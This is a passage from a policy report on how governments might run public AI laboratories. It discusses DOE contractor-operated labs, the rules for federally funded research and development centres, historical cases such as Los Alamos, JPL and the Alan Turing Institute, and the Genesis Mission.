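The department may hold a competition when a contract ends, or extend the contract without one. The current list in the DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* shows that practice varies widely. Fermilab got a new contract after a competition in 2024, and Jefferson Lab did in 2026. Their operators could stay until 2044 and 2046 if they earn every extension. The University of California last competed for Berkeley Lab in 2005, and has a contract until 2030. Battelle, a research non-profit, runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under a contract from 1965 that the department has never opened to competition. Stanford's contract for the SLAC accelerator laboratory dates from 1962.

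Gallo's (2026) report for Congress, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, gives reasons to avoid frequent competitions. In 2009 the department estimated that each one took about 18 months of its staff's time and cost a bidder $3 million to $5 million. It also found that, in most cases, new operators had not performed better than the old ones. The choice of bidders can also be narrow. When Los Alamos got a new operator in 2018, partly because of safety concerns, the winning group included the University of California, which had been part of the outgoing team.

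Changing a laboratory's operator is less disruptive than closing the laboratory, because the buildings and equipment stay and most employees usually move to the new operator's payroll. This helps a government that wants to remove an AI lab's management but keep its researchers, although researchers loyal to the old management might still leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

Officials also need a way to stop dangerous work before a contract ends. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stop Work and Shutdown Authority* lets any department employee order work to stop if the operator is causing substantial harm, or an imminent danger, to the environment or to people's health and safety. Only the contracting officer, the federal official responsible for the contract, may stop work for other reasons. Jefferson Lab's contract has a clause with the same title.

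These clauses suit a chemical leak better than an AI emergency. An employee who found that someone was copying a model's weights might struggle to show an imminent danger to health, and if they couldn't, they would have to reach the contracting officer. The contract for an AI lab should name digital emergencies and say who can halt a training run or cut a model off from the internet. The operator could also stop its own work, but a long stoppage is expensive. After a security lapse and a laser accident, Los Alamos closed for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million.

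People who study the laboratories disagree about how closely the department should watch them. In 2013, three think tanks from across the political spectrum complained that hundreds of officials in site offices were checking decisions that belonged to the laboratories' managers. But the government's auditors have kept at least part of the department's contract management on their list of high-risk areas since the early 1990s. Both complaints can be true, since officials can approve every purchase and still miss the start of a serious problem. For an AI lab, a few capable inspectors with access to the training runs would be more useful than a large office that approved travel and chip orders.

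### What makes a laboratory an FFRDC

All but one of the department's laboratories are also federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, reserves this status for bodies that meet a special long-term research need that neither the government's own staff nor its existing contractors could meet as effectively. According to Gallo, 12 federal agencies sponsored 41 FFRDCs in February 2026. The centres did more than $31 billion of federally funded research in 2024.

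An FFRDC has more access to the government than an ordinary contractor does. It can see sensitive government data and other suppliers' confidential information, work alongside government employees, and use government facilities. In return, it must act in the public interest, stay objective, avoid conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. An AI laboratory with this status might study classified information about foreign models, or commercial secrets that private labs had given to the government.

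That access is the reason for the limits on competition. OpenAI would be foolish to share the details of an unreleased model with a laboratory that was about to launch a rival. The long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation states that it is "not the Government's intent" for an FFRDC to use its privileged information or facilities to compete with the private sector. A rewritten version, *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), states that FFRDCs "must not" do so.

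The two versions both exist because the government is still rewriting its purchasing rules. In 2025 it told agencies to adopt the new wording through temporary departures from the old rules, according to the National Law Review. Formal rulemaking began in June 2026, but the first four proposals do not cover the research rules (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). A new laboratory should plan for the stricter wording.

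The agreement between an FFRDC and its sponsor must also forbid the FFRDC from competing with other organisations for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. This ban doesn't apply to the operator's other businesses. A university could run a public AI laboratory and sell AI services through a separate unit, but it would need to keep the laboratory's secrets from that unit.

An agency that wants to create an FFRDC must first check that nobody else can meet the need effectively. It must usually publish its plan at least 90 days before issuing the contract. It must also define the mission clearly, control costs, notify the White House science office, and make sure that the government has the expertise to judge the work. The head of the agency must approve. The sponsoring agreement can last at most five years, and the agency must review the need for the laboratory before each renewal.

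Since 1993, yearly spending laws have barred the defence department from setting up new FFRDCs, and Congress also caps the staff time the department can buy from its existing ones. A new AI laboratory would be easier to set up under the energy or commerce department.

### Could the public use it?

Under its contract, Berkeley Lab opens its research facilities to "qualified investigators". With suitable agreements, universities, companies and other public bodies may also use the site. The national laboratories already serve thousands of outsiders, but these are generally people or organisations with a defined project.

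Researchers can apply for free time on the department's supercomputers if they intend to publish their results. Users who keep their results secret normally pay the full cost. Scientists from universities, companies and government compete each year for time on the largest machines, at Argonne and Oak Ridge, through a program called INCITE. Expert panels judge the merit of each project, and the laboratories check that it needs such a large machine.

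A laboratory can also do paid work for an outside customer. Berkeley Lab may work for other federal agencies, states and companies if the department agrees and the work supports the laboratory's missions. The customer normally covers the full cost. According to Gallo, outside work at an Office of Science laboratory needs an in-depth review if it exceeds 20% of the laboratory's operating budget. The threshold is meant to prevent outside work from crowding out the department's own research.

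In a joint research agreement, a laboratory and a company work on a problem together. Both can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but only the company can contribute money. The company can negotiate for rights to resulting inventions, and some of the results can stay confidential for up to five years. The Trump administration has been encouraging the laboratories to work with frontier AI companies, notably through the Genesis Mission, a programme that connects AI with the department's supercomputers. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that such work makes any theft of intellectual property more damaging.

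None of these channels was designed for a chatbot with millions of users, most of whom would have no research project and no contract. The table shows how far each could accommodate such a service. The entries are inferences from the current rules, since no laboratory appears to have tested these channels with a mass AI service.

| Service | Closest existing channel | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
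| Model access for scientists | Computer time awarded on merit | Few legal ones, but the laboratory would have to ration use |
| A model for another federal agency | Paid outside work | Private firms must be unable to supply the service |
| A product developed with a company | Joint research agreement | The company would normally run and sell the product |
| Open weights for anyone to download | Publication and technology transfer | Security review, and possible complaints from competitors |
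| A chatbot for the general public | None | No clear legal purpose, no budget, and the limits on competition |

A general chatbot would run on government-owned machines and compete directly with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so it would probably break the ban on using privileged facilities to compete. A tutor for a language that companies neglect would be easier to defend. But the rules also forbid an FFRDC from engaging in "quantity production or manufacturing" unless legislation allows it. The phrase was written with physical goods in mind, but a rival might argue that answering billions of requests counts as quantity production.

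The administration could relax some of these limits itself, because they are regulations, but it could not provide the money so easily. Agencies may spend appropriations only on the purposes Congress approved them for, and must usually pass the fees they collect to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep the money. A statute for a public AI service would therefore have to authorise the service, fund inference or let the laboratory keep its fees, and specify which limits on competition no longer applied. It should also set rules for users' conversations, which the laboratories' research agreements were not designed to protect.

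Congress could instead give the public service to an agency and leave the research to a laboratory. Weather forecasting is a good precedent. The National Center for Atmospheric Research, an FFRDC, helped develop forecasting models that the National Weather Service, a federal agency, has used to produce free forecasts for everyone. Similarly, an AI laboratory could develop a model and an agency or government corporation could run it. Private firms might still object to the service, but the organisation serving the public would not need access to their secrets.

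### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Department of Commerce to sponsor a new FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory. It would develop better ways to measure what AI models can do and how they are likely to behave, and use these methods to support national and international standards. It would look for security weaknesses, such as hidden behaviours or ways to make a model reveal dangerous biological information. It would also help officials decide which models and chips might need export controls.

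The laboratory would test models and advise the government, and would not sell AI services. It might train small models for experiments, but most of its work would use models that others had already trained, which would keep costs down. The proposal estimates that computing for evaluation would cost millions of dollars a year, compared with tens or hundreds of millions to train an industry-scale model from scratch.

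The smaller of the two versions, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It could do some useful work quickly and show whether the idea was worth expanding. The Federation compares the testbed's budget with that of the Commerce Department's cybersecurity FFRDC, which spent $23.6 million of federal research money in 2024, according to Gallo.

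The full version of the laboratory would be similar in size to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a yearly budget of about $130 million. Los Alamos spends roughly 30 times as much. Even the full version would be modest by federal standards, and far too small to develop frontier models.

It might also be too small for its own plans. A budget of $130 million for 700 people is about $186,000 each, which has to cover computers, offices and support as well as pay. The Federation reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most federal salaries. The laboratory would need a larger budget than the institute's, or a much smaller staff.

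The case for an FFRDC depends heavily on hiring. Its operator could pay more and recruit faster than the civil service. The Federation adds that some senior researchers are leaving industry for much lower university salaries because they want to choose their own problems and publish the results. A laboratory that offered this freedom could attract people who would never join a government department. That is plausible for research on how models work, but less so for routine testing, which the laboratory would also have to do to its sponsor's deadlines.

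Even if the laboratory's experts work outside the government, the agency that sponsors it needs its own experts to judge their work. The Federation would give this job to CAISI, but it also cites CAISI's hiring problems as one of its main arguments for the new laboratory. It proposes expanding CAISI as well, which should probably happen before the laboratory is created.

Commerce would also have to show that existing organisations could not do the work. The Federation points out that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defence, and that Los Alamos and Berkeley mainly use AI to speed up science. But it suggests that a non-profit devoted to AI measurement could run the laboratory. That non-profit might object that Commerce could hire it under an ordinary contract instead. The best answer is that testing frontier models requires lasting access to government secrets and confidential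 information from many companies, which is harder to arrange through a series of short contracts.

Judging by earlier cases, setting up the laboratory would take about 18 months from the first announcement. Commerce gave notice of its cybersecurity FFRDC on 22 April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE, a non-profit that runs several of these centres, on 24 September 2014. Several generations of AI models can appear in that time. A government that wanted to start sooner could expand CAISI in the meantime, or ask an existing laboratory to begin the work if it fell within that laboratory's mission.

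Schneier and Sanders propose a very different laboratory, which would take over the product research of OpenAI and Anthropic and keep developing leading models for the public. They describe frontier AI as a gap in the $200 billion that the federal government spends on research and development. They would limit training according to its cost and public benefit, and aim for useful products instead of artificial general intelligence.

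Their plan to separate research from computing fits the laboratory system better than a single public AI company would, because a utility could deal with the customers. But the laboratory's models would still compete with models from Google and other private developers, so Congress would probably have to exempt the laboratory from the FFRDC rules or create it in some other form.

Combining the two laboratories would be difficult. Google might let the Federation's laboratory examine a secret model because the laboratory had nothing to sell. If the same researchers were building a competitor, Google would have good reason to refuse, and the rules on conflicts of interest would support its objection. A government that wanted to build frontier models and also test everyone else's would need two laboratories, with different operators and a strict barrier between their data.

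## How have earlier public laboratories performed?

The US government was behind the atomic bomb, the space programme and the early internet, which people who want a public AI laboratory often cite as examples. Companies and universities did much of the work on all three, however, and a list of famous successes leaves out the public projects that failed.

### Counting the inventions that a government led

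In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held a three-hour online workshop to estimate how likely the US government was to lead the development of advanced AI. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives the results. The participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the defence department, the CIA and an energy department laboratory.

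The participants imagined that an American developer builds, by the end of 2035, an AI system that makes the best teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. They then estimated the chance that the government had "led" the project, meaning that it both decided when development started and stopped and acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit. The project would not count if the president could halt a company's training run but let the company finish and release the model itself. The export controls and early access of 2026 would not count either.

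To help them, the organisers sorted 35 past American innovations into five classes and worked out how often the government had led the project in the same sense.

| Class | Why it might resemble advanced AI | Government-led share |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | Governments can outspend companies | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | Uncertain rewards put off investors | 63% |
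| Technologies with both helpful and harmful uses | Armed forces and companies both want them | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies, used across the economy | Companies can profit from them | 40% |
| Important past AI models | Private labs already do most of the work | 23% |

A statistical tool that gave every class equal weight put the chance of a government-led project at 59%. The participants' average estimate was lower, at 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates because of the historical data, but most ended close to their initial estimates.

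The participants thought a public laboratory was one of the less likely ways for the government to lead. They gave a single government laboratory a 4% chance, even though the definition included contractor-run ones such as Lawrence Livermore. They gave 14% to a consortium of several labs, 9% to a contract with one private company, 4% to a company that the government nationalised partway through the project, and 3% to a company that the government legally compelled to do the work. Four participants said that government laboratories were far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent. One pointed out that none of the 35 historical cases involved nationalisation.

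The historical shares are weak evidence about how well public laboratories perform, because the list contains only completed innovations. It shows who led the successes but not how often public projects succeed. For example, the list leaves out the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, because the expected cost had more than doubled.

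Each share also depends on only a few cases, so a different judgement about one project could move it by around ten percentage points. The choice of class matters even more, because the starting figure is 78% for someone who thinks of advanced AI as a megaproject but 23% for someone who thinks of it as the next AI model. The organisers excluded work that was not purely American, including the Human Genome Project, a major public success.

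Many of the cases also date from a time when the government funded most American research and development. Its share was about two-thirds in the mid-1960s and is about a fifth today. One participant noted that government-led projects have become rarer since the Cold War.

Finally, "government-led" covers much more than projects built in public laboratories. The most common government-led projects in the data were consortia and private contracts, such as those under which Lockheed Martin develops fighter jets. The data therefore support the claim that governments can get new technology built, but provide much less evidence on whether governments should own the laboratories where it is built.

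### The atomic laboratories

The Manhattan Project is the best-known example of a government-led consortium. The US Army directed it, the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and companies such as DuPont built and operated the factories. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. By the end of that year the project had cost about $1.9 billion. More than 80% of the money went to the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos. An AI project would probably also spend much more on its computing centres than on its researchers' salaries.

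The scientists at Los Alamos had one goal and considerable freedom in how to reach it. In 1944 they discovered that the plutonium from the reactors would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. Within weeks, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the laboratory around a much harder design. The scientists also had advantages that a public AI lab would not have. Most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding, and no company was offering the physicists several times their salary to do similar work.

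After the war, many scientists campaigned against a bill in Congress that they thought would leave the armed forces with too much power over the laboratories. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave the programme to a commission of five civilians, which took over at the start of 1947 and kept the contractors. Los Alamos had lost many of its leading scientists by then, but it recovered and tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952.

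Although the commission was under civilian control, nuclear weapons remained its main work for years, and the Act made information about them secret from the moment anyone produced it. The workshop participants put the chance of military or intelligence control of a government-led AI project at 46%, but a civilian department could end up running much the same programme.

Los Alamos later became known for poor security and management. In 2000, hard drives containing nuclear weapons data disappeared and turned up behind a photocopier. In January 2003 the director resigned during a scandal over employees' purchases, and the energy department soon decided to open the contract to competition for the first time. The costly shutdown of 2004 began partly because two computer disks seemed to be missing. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and that the inventory was wrong.

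A consortium that included the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel took over Los Alamos in 2006. The Department of Energy hoped that industrial managers and a bigger reward would improve the laboratory's performance, and raised the maximum yearly fee from under $10 million to about $79 million. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst at an underground storage site in New Mexico because workers had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter. The site closed for almost three years. The department cut the consortium's fee for that year by about 90%, and a new operator took over the laboratory in 2018.

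These failures were outside the laboratory's research, but similar ones could be disastrous at an AI lab, where a thief could copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place. One workshop participant expected private contractors to have weaker cybersecurity than government laboratories. The history of Los Alamos is a reason not to assume that they do, and to check security directly rather than rely on ownership or a larger fee.

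### Caltech and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has built many of America's most successful planetary spacecraft. It grew out of a project by graduate students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), who tried and failed to launch a small rocket near Pasadena in October 1936, according to The Planetary Society's *JPL at 90*. Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science* (2007) reports that a $1,000 grant from the National Academy of Sciences rescued the group in 1939. The head of the Army Air Corps had become interested in rockets that could help aircraft take off from short runways. The Army paid for the laboratory until 1958, when it passed to the new space agency, NASA, but Caltech has managed it throughout.

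The Federation of American Scientists uses the Perseverance rover to show how NASA and JPL divide the work. In 2011 the National Academies recommended a mission to bring back samples from Mars. NASA decided to send a new rover and asked JPL to build and operate it. JPL's engineers worked out how to land the one-tonne vehicle, which reached Mars in 2021 and began collecting samples.

JPL also had time to learn from failure. The first six spacecraft in its Ranger programme, which aimed to photograph the Moon at close range, failed between 1961 and 1964. Congress held hearings and NASA demanded changes, but neither ended the programme, and the seventh spacecraft sent back thousands of pictures. An investor, or a government that had promised voters a working product, might have given up sooner.

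JPL's funding has been less stable than its relationship with Caltech. In 2023 an independent review estimated that returning the Mars samples to Earth would cost $8 billion to $11 billion. With the mission's funding in doubt, JPL laid off about 530 employees in February 2024, and further rounds of layoffs followed. If an AI lab lost a tenth of its staff over a budget dispute, many of them would probably join its competitors.

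In May 2026 NASA (2026) announced that it would hold the first competition to run JPL. It said that the growth of the space industry might have produced capable bidders, and that a competition would test whether another manager could work faster or more cheaply. NASA's administrator praised the laboratory's record in the same announcement, so the decision isn't evidence that Caltech has failed. The current contract, worth up to $30 billion, expires in September 2028. The Planetary Society reported in November that Texas A&M University had submitted a bid. This was presumably an early expression of interest, since NASA's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Competitive Procurement* (2026) schedules formal proposals for the third quarter of 2027.

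### When the sponsor tries to manage the research

In 2014 Congress ordered a review of all 17 energy department laboratories. The nine members of the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015) visited every laboratory and concluded that the laboratories were of great value to the country but were not reaching their full potential. They found that the department was micromanaging the laboratories with too many milestones, budget restrictions and detailed rules instead of leaving the methods to the contractors.

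The commission blamed both the laboratories and the department. Some laboratories hid emerging problems from the department, talked to Congress without its knowledge, and quietly started new programmes to take areas of work from one another. The department stopped trusting them and tightened its control, which gave the laboratories more reason to withhold information. Well-publicised failures in security, safety and project management had also led Congress to impose tighter budget controls and order more studies.

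As a remedy, the commission proposed that each laboratory and the department agree on a plan of less than ten pages for the coming year. The laboratory would then be free to carry out the plan, provided it was open about what it was doing. Good performance would earn more freedom, and bad performance would bring closer supervision for that laboratory alone. The commission also wanted to replace fees that depend on yearly grades with fixed fees, because it thought greater independence was a stronger incentive than money. Los Alamos's experience after 2006 supports that view.

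*Making the National Labs More Effective* (Conover, 2016) reports that T.J. Glauthier, one of the commission's chairs, told Congress the relationship was "broken". E&E News reported that the chairs thought relations were better at the laboratories under the department's Office of Science, which do mostly unclassified research. The commission gave Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest as examples of laboratories that had repaired their relations over the previous decade. Trust is probably easier to build when a mistake cannot reveal a weapon design, so an AI lab with dangerous models might have more trouble building it than Brookhaven did.

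One member of the commission, Charles Elachi, was the director of JPL at the time and had an obvious interest in freedom for laboratories. But Ambrose (2016) reported in *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* that the energy department largely agreed with the findings. Many of the more than 50 reviews from the previous four decades had contained the same complaints, and none of the reviews had led to thorough reform. A government that founded an AI lab on this model should expect the same tendency towards micromanagement, even if everyone involved knows about the problem.

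The commission also compared contractor-run laboratories with the only one the department ran itself, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. It found that this laboratory did not consistently match the best of the others, and suggested that the department consider handing the laboratory's research to a contractor. But one laboratory is a small sample, and this one spent only about 10% of its budget on its own research and the rest on outside projects and managing them. Civil servants can do excellent science. Four physicists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that now houses the government's AI testing centre, won Nobel Prizes between 1997 and 2012.

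### Two British laboratories return to the state

Britain tried contractor operation at two laboratories and later abandoned it. One of them, the National Physical Laboratory, was founded in 1900 and maintains the country's measurement standards. Alan Turing designed an early computer there in the 1940s and left partly because he was frustrated by how slowly the laboratory was building it. In the 1960s its researchers helped invent packet switching, which divides data into small blocks and is still used by the internet.

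In 1995 the government hired Serco, an outsourcing company, to run the laboratory. The government let the contract lapse at the end of 2014 and took over the company that employed the staff. Ministers wanted the laboratory to have closer ties with universities, and brought in the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey as partners. They did not accuse Serco of running the laboratory badly.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, had more problems. Contractors ran it from 1993. Government auditors reported that by 2020 the cost of a new warhead assembly plant had risen from £734 million to about £1.8 billion, and the plant was about six years late. In November 2020 the defence ministry announced it would end its contract with a consortium of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs years early. The ministry became the establishment's sole owner in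 July 2021, saying a simpler arrangement would suit the work ahead.

It is difficult to tell whether public ownership has improved the establishment's performance, because so much of its work is secret. The auditors also blamed the ministry for some of the plant's problems, and a change of owner would not fix those. The transfer was fairly simple, though. The state already owned the site, and a separate company employed the staff, so the ministry could take that company's shares without moving thousands of people to a new employer. A government that hires a contractor to run an AI lab could require the same structure from the beginning. It could then take the lab back without first persuading each researcher to sign a new contract.

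### The dispute over the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity that universities founded in 2015 with government support. In June 2023 the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called for the government to wind down the institute's functions. In a report quoted by Times Higher Education, they wrote that it "has demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of AI. They also complained that Britain depended too heavily on Google DeepMind, which had produced most of the country's top AI papers in 2020.

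Blair and Hague wanted a new national laboratory called Sentinel, which would test advanced AI and learn how to control it. It would be free to recruit the best technical people and work quickly with companies. They thought it was better not to fund such a laboratory at all than to give it too little money to matter internationally.

The institute's director, Adrian Smith, replied that their comments were ill-informed and that they had not consulted widely enough. He said the institute's job was to apply AI to national problems, bring experts together and give the government advice it could trust. He also asked for significant new investment in AI research.

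Both sides had a point, since the institute had not produced anything to rival DeepMind's models, but nobody had given it the means to do so. DeepMind was spending about £1 billion a year before it merged with Google's other AI research group. In 2024 the government promised the institute £100 million over five years, which is £20 million a year, or about a fiftieth of DeepMind's spending. The comparison mainly shows that a small research network cannot do the work of a frontier lab, and it leaves open whether a well-funded public lab would fail.

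Later reviews criticised the institute for reasons that had little to do with DeepMind. In 2024 an independent panel praised its research, but Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported that the institute's governance was holding it back. More than a dozen universities backed the institute, and each had its own projects to protect. Such a network can produce many good papers without putting enough people or computers on one large task.

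In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the institute to focus on defence, national security and "sovereign capability", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. Employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw its funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The institute agreed to the new focus in August. Employees also complained to the charity regulator about its leadership and culture, and Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported that the chief executive, Jean Innes, was stepping down. Kyle changed jobs in the month her departure was reported, but the government kept to his plan.

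A review by UKRI, the public body that distributes most of the institute's money, followed in April 2026. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* again recognised excellent science, but judged the institute's value for money and fit with national priorities "not yet satisfactory" and recommended a single mission centred on resilience, security and defence. By the end of November, another review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

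The Alan Turing Institute's new head, George Williamson, used to run a government unit that builds equipment for British spies. In October, four months after the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models, he said that the UK should not depend solely on AI that others could switch off. But he does not plan to compete with the frontier labs, whose budgets the institute cannot match. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head* (Stan, 2026) reports that he would rather build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. This goal is more realistic than catching up with DeepMind, and the institute can measure its progress by counting the start-ups that use the models.

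### What a consumer AI service would lack

The successful laboratories generally had a defined mission, funding that lasted for years, and freedom to choose their methods. These conditions do not guarantee success. Los Alamos had a clear mission and a large budget when it lost hard drives, and the British warhead plant had both when its costs doubled. But the Super Collider lost its funding, the Turing Institute lacked a single mission, and the energy laboratories complained most about losing their freedom. A chatbot for the general public would have trouble meeting any of the three conditions.

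Judging whether a general assistant has succeeded is much harder than seeing whether a rover has landed, because a student, a nurse and a small business want different things from the assistant, and what they want changes as private products improve. A narrower service would be easier to judge. A government could check, for example, whether an assistant gave correct answers about welfare benefits.

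Funding is a problem for a public AI service because it costs more to run as more people use it. GPS is probably the best example of a free public technology with billions of users. The US armed forces run it, and contractors build the satellites. The satellites broadcast the same signal to everyone, so an additional user costs the government nothing. But every request to an AI model uses chips and electricity. If a public chatbot became twice as popular as expected, the operator would need more money from the legislature, or would have to charge people or limit their use.

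It would also be hard to give the laboratory technical freedom. NASA can choose a destination and leave the landing system to JPL because few voters care how it works. But engineers' decisions about a chatbot's training and filters affect what it tells people about elections, medicine and religion. Politicians would have a legitimate interest in some of those decisions and a selfish interest in others. A rule that officials set the goals and experts choose the methods would not define which decisions politicians should leave to the engineers.

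France once built a popular consumer service with the help of a public research centre. In the early 1980s its state telephone service began giving households a small terminal called Minitel, which they could use to look up telephone numbers, book trains and send messages. The state ran the network and charged people for the time they spent on most services, while private firms supplied much of the content and took a share of the income. About 25 million people used Minitel at its peak. The charges paid for its growth, and the engineers avoided many political arguments by leaving the content to others. But the terminals changed little while personal computers and the web improved quickly, and Minitel closed in 2012. A public chatbot would face several better rivals from its first day, while Minitel had more than a decade before one arrived.

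## What AI models and services do public bodies already provide?

Public bodies mostly provide computing time for researchers, and models that people can download and run if they have powerful enough machines. Few governments have tried to give everyone an AI assistant the way France gave households Minitel terminals.

Sitaraman and Parek sort these efforts into four approaches. In outsourced provision, a government pays or persuades companies to supply AI for public use. In networked collaboration, it funds universities and research institutes, which largely decide for themselves what to build. In state-corporation fusion, a state that already owns or invests in major companies can steer AI development through them. The fourth is the public option, which the government funds and runs. One country can use several approaches at once, so the categories fit individual projects better than whole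 countries.

Outsourcing is quick because the companies already have the machines, but choosing the lowest bids can lead to poor quality. India's AI programme seeks computing power from the lowest bidders first, and Sitaraman and Parek report concerns that this encourages companies to offer chips near the end of their useful lives. India also runs a competition for software that solves public problems. Winners receive up to 10 million rupees (roughly $110,000) and keep the rights to their work, but must let the government use it for four years.

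Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, has had a chatbot since January 2025. Any citizen can use it for free, without registering, to ask about more than 2,300 public services. A large technology company supplies the chatbot, according to Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*. The Portuguese state decides what the portal contains but depends on the company for the chatbot's model.

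### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme also relies heavily on companies, although a public agency leads it. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the department is building a platform to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and AI systems. The mission has no legal form of its own. Because it is based on an executive order, a later president could redirect it with another order unless Congress writes it into law.

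Its budget depends on what you count. Federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it by July 2026, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). That is about 11 times the budget request for the department's earlier AI programme, which Sitaraman and Pascal thought too small. But the commitments come from more than a dozen agencies, and the department's open competition for research teams offered only $293 million.

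About 5,000 teams applied to the competition and 278 won awards in the first round, according to Sina's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026). In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total, and six smaller ones. The first year's total was 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

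Universities lead at least half of the 12 larger projects. A team at the University of California, Irvine, is building a system to map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal power. Berkeley Lab is developing shared software to help national laboratories design and run particle accelerators. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, is making a digital copy of its experimental fusion machine. These projects may all benefit the public eventually, but none is a service the public can use.

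Companies give to the Genesis Mission as well as receive from it. In October, 11 companies promised its consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. Teams applying for the larger grants had to include a private partner, and more companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits.

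The $2.4 billion is nearly half the federal commitment, but credits are worth less than cash. Each company presumably values its credits at its own prices, and a laboratory can normally spend them only with the company that gave them. Teams that build their software around a donor's chips or models may also find it hard to switch providers when the credits run out.

The department also wants to develop Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research, with Arcee AI, an American company whose largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters. Under the plan in Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will find the computing power, prepare the data, and train, test and release the model. Scientists at the national laboratories will supply material the department has cleared for release, define realistic tasks and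 judge whether the results are sound.

Arcee plans to train the model in "workbenches" that imitate a scientist's working conditions. These include old Fortran code, half-finished simulations, conflicting records and tools that fail. To succeed, the model must carry a piece of research from plan to report, recover when something breaks, and leave a record that another researcher can check. People will still approve decisions about safety, publication and the use of resources. The model will not have general access to the department's systems.

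Open weights suit a laboratory because it can run the model on its own machines, adapt it to a narrow field, and keep the same version for years so that others can repeat the results. The laboratory also keeps access if the supplier withdraws the model, as Anthropic had to do with two of its models in June 2026.

As of August, the Department of Energy had not announced the size or design of Genesis-Science-1, according to Sina. It was inviting universities, companies and laboratories to contribute data and tests, and expected to open further rounds every three months (Department of Energy, 2026). Neither the department's invitation nor Arcee's announcement states what training will cost or who will pay for it.

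The Genesis Mission may be reducing the funding available to some scientists. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs it, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Gil and the reports could be describing the same budget. If the department moves money from ordinary physics grants to physics projects that use AI, it can truthfully say it still spends the money on physics, even though physicists whose work doesn't need AI have lost a source of funding. The department could settle the matter by publishing what each field received before and after the mission began, with Genesis awards listed separately.

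Genesis therefore provides public data, instruments and supercomputer time, mainly to scientists whose projects were selected through a competition. It mostly buys its models from private labs or receives them as gifts. Meta reported in July that some of the first projects were using its models, including work at Berkeley Lab. Genesis-Science-1 would change this only partly, since a company, Arcee, would build it, but the laboratories could keep running it if Arcee failed or lost interest.

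The government has more bargaining power than this suggests. According to Sina, a White House report on science said in July that a few companies hold the frontier models and the skills to train them, while public agencies and laboratories hold much of the most valuable scientific data and equipment. A company that wants to train on that data needs the department's consent. In return, the department could ask for a lasting right to run the resulting model, which would be worth more to its scientists than temporary credits.

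### Models from universities and public laboratories

Institutions that collaborate in a network often start by sharing a computer. New York State helps pay for Empire AI, a computing centre in Buffalo, but scientists at the centre's partner universities make the technical decisions. Dawn, a British public supercomputer at Cambridge, uses Intel chips, while its sister machine in Bristol uses Nvidia chips. Dawn's designers chose Intel partly because software written for Nvidia chips is hard to move to another maker's.

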